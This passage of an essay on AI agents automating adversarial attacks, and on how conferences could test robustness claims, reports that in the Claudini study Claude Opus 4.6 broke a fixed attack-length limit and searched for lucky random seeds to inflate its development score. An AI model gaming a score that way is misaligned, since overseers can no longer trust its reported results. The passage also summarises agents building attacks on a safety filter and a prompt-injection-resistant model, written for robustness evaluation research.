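| Strongest ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two single models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. A venue should therefore test its agent on untidy research code before relying on it.

Scores on the real defences were rising quickly. In the March 2025 version, the best agent had broken 21%. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models, but agents have become far better at programming and research since 2025, so 37% is probably well below what the best ones could do now.

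Some of the successes may not have required an attack designed for the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that some of its defences fall to standard gradient-free attacks, and that others had already been broken in published papers that the models may have seen in training. Giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much with the models of early 2025. *AutoAdvExBench* also warns against treating a success on the benchmark as a definitive break of the original defence, because the version attacked may have been simplified or run with poor settings.

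*Claudini* (2026) tested newer agents on attacking language models. The agents had a library of more than 30 published attack methods and a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. Without human help, they developed methods that succeeded on up to 80% of harmful test requests against an open safety filter, compared with less than 50% for the best existing method. The new methods succeeded 100% of the time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best existing method.

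The paper argues that a robustness claim for any new defence is not credible unless the defence at least withstands attacks designed by such agents. This is a reasonable minimum, because an adversarial example within the threat model counts against the defence whether a person or an agent designed the attack. But "withstood an agent" means little without the agent's name, its computing budget and the time it had, and the standard will rise with every new model.

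The agents in *Claudini* also cheated. Late in one run, Claude Opus 4.6 began to exceed a fixed limit on the attack's length and to search for random seeds that happened to score well. Its score on the development task improved, but its results on separate test cases did not. A venue therefore has to keep the scoring outside the agent's control.

### Was the 2020 view wrong?

An AI agent can read the paper describing a defence, find the component that blocks the gradient and write a replacement for it. The automatic tools available in 2020 ran the same procedure on every defence, so Tramèr and colleagues had good reason to write that year that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

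The strongest objection to agents is that they have few new ideas. *Claudini* found that they mostly combined parts of existing methods and tuned the settings, and that they did much worse without the library. But Tramèr and colleagues used well-known tools to break all thirteen defences they studied. The skill was mostly in choosing the right tool and loss for each defence, which is closer to what agents already do. It now seems that adaptive attacks can be at least partly automated. The published results do not yet show that agents can replace an expert, since even the ensemble failed on 63% of the real defences in 2025. Some of those defences may have been robust, so the share of weak defences it missed may be lower.

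### What a failed attack means

An agent's successful attack is easy to verify from the altered images, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the defense is robust, because the agent may have misread the code, run out of time or followed a useless gradient.

A failed attack can still be weak evidence if we know how good the agent is. Suppose that a share w of robustness claims is wrong, and that the agent refutes a wrong claim with probability s and never refutes a correct one. After a failed attack, the probability that the claim is wrong is

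$$\frac{w(1-s)}{w(1-s) + (1-w)}$$

If half of all claims are wrong and the agent detects 40% of the wrong ones, a failed attack lowers the probability that a claim is wrong from 50% to 37.5%. If the agent detects 90% of them, a failed attack lowers it to 9%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a new kind of defence, and, as with AutoAttack, the rate will fall if researchers use the same agent while developing their methods.

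The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues could help to show whether the agent's failure on a particular model means anything.

### What a venue could require today

A conference could start with papers that claim improved robustness and that it has provisionally accepted, which would keep the number of models manageable. It could ask their authors for the exact checkpoint and a script that runs the complete defence, in confidence if necessary. The organisers would then:

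- run AutoAttack if it suits the model, followed by an agent that the authors did not choose
- attack the main baseline with the same agent and computing budget
- use a separate program to check the altered images and count the errors
- let the authors respond before anyone decides what to do about the paper, as STAI-X did.

A quick screening tool could help decide which models need the attacks that take the most compute. *Auto-ART* reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged for gradient masking really had the problem. That figure doesn't count masked models that the tool failed to flag, so a paper should not be exempt from those attacks just because the tool flags nothing.

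The conference should publish the lowest accuracy found, along with the agent's version and budget. It should not award a badge for surviving the attacks, because readers could mistake the badge for proof of robustness. It should also accept later results. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) proposes that publishers of conference proceedings take submissions that verify the code of published papers, and a similar system could accept stronger attacks.

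If the organisers don't have the resources to attack every model, they could announce that they will attack the models from a random sample of papers. Authors would then have a reason to test their defences properly, even those whose papers are never chosen. The sample would also provide an estimate of how often robustness claims fail under a known attack.
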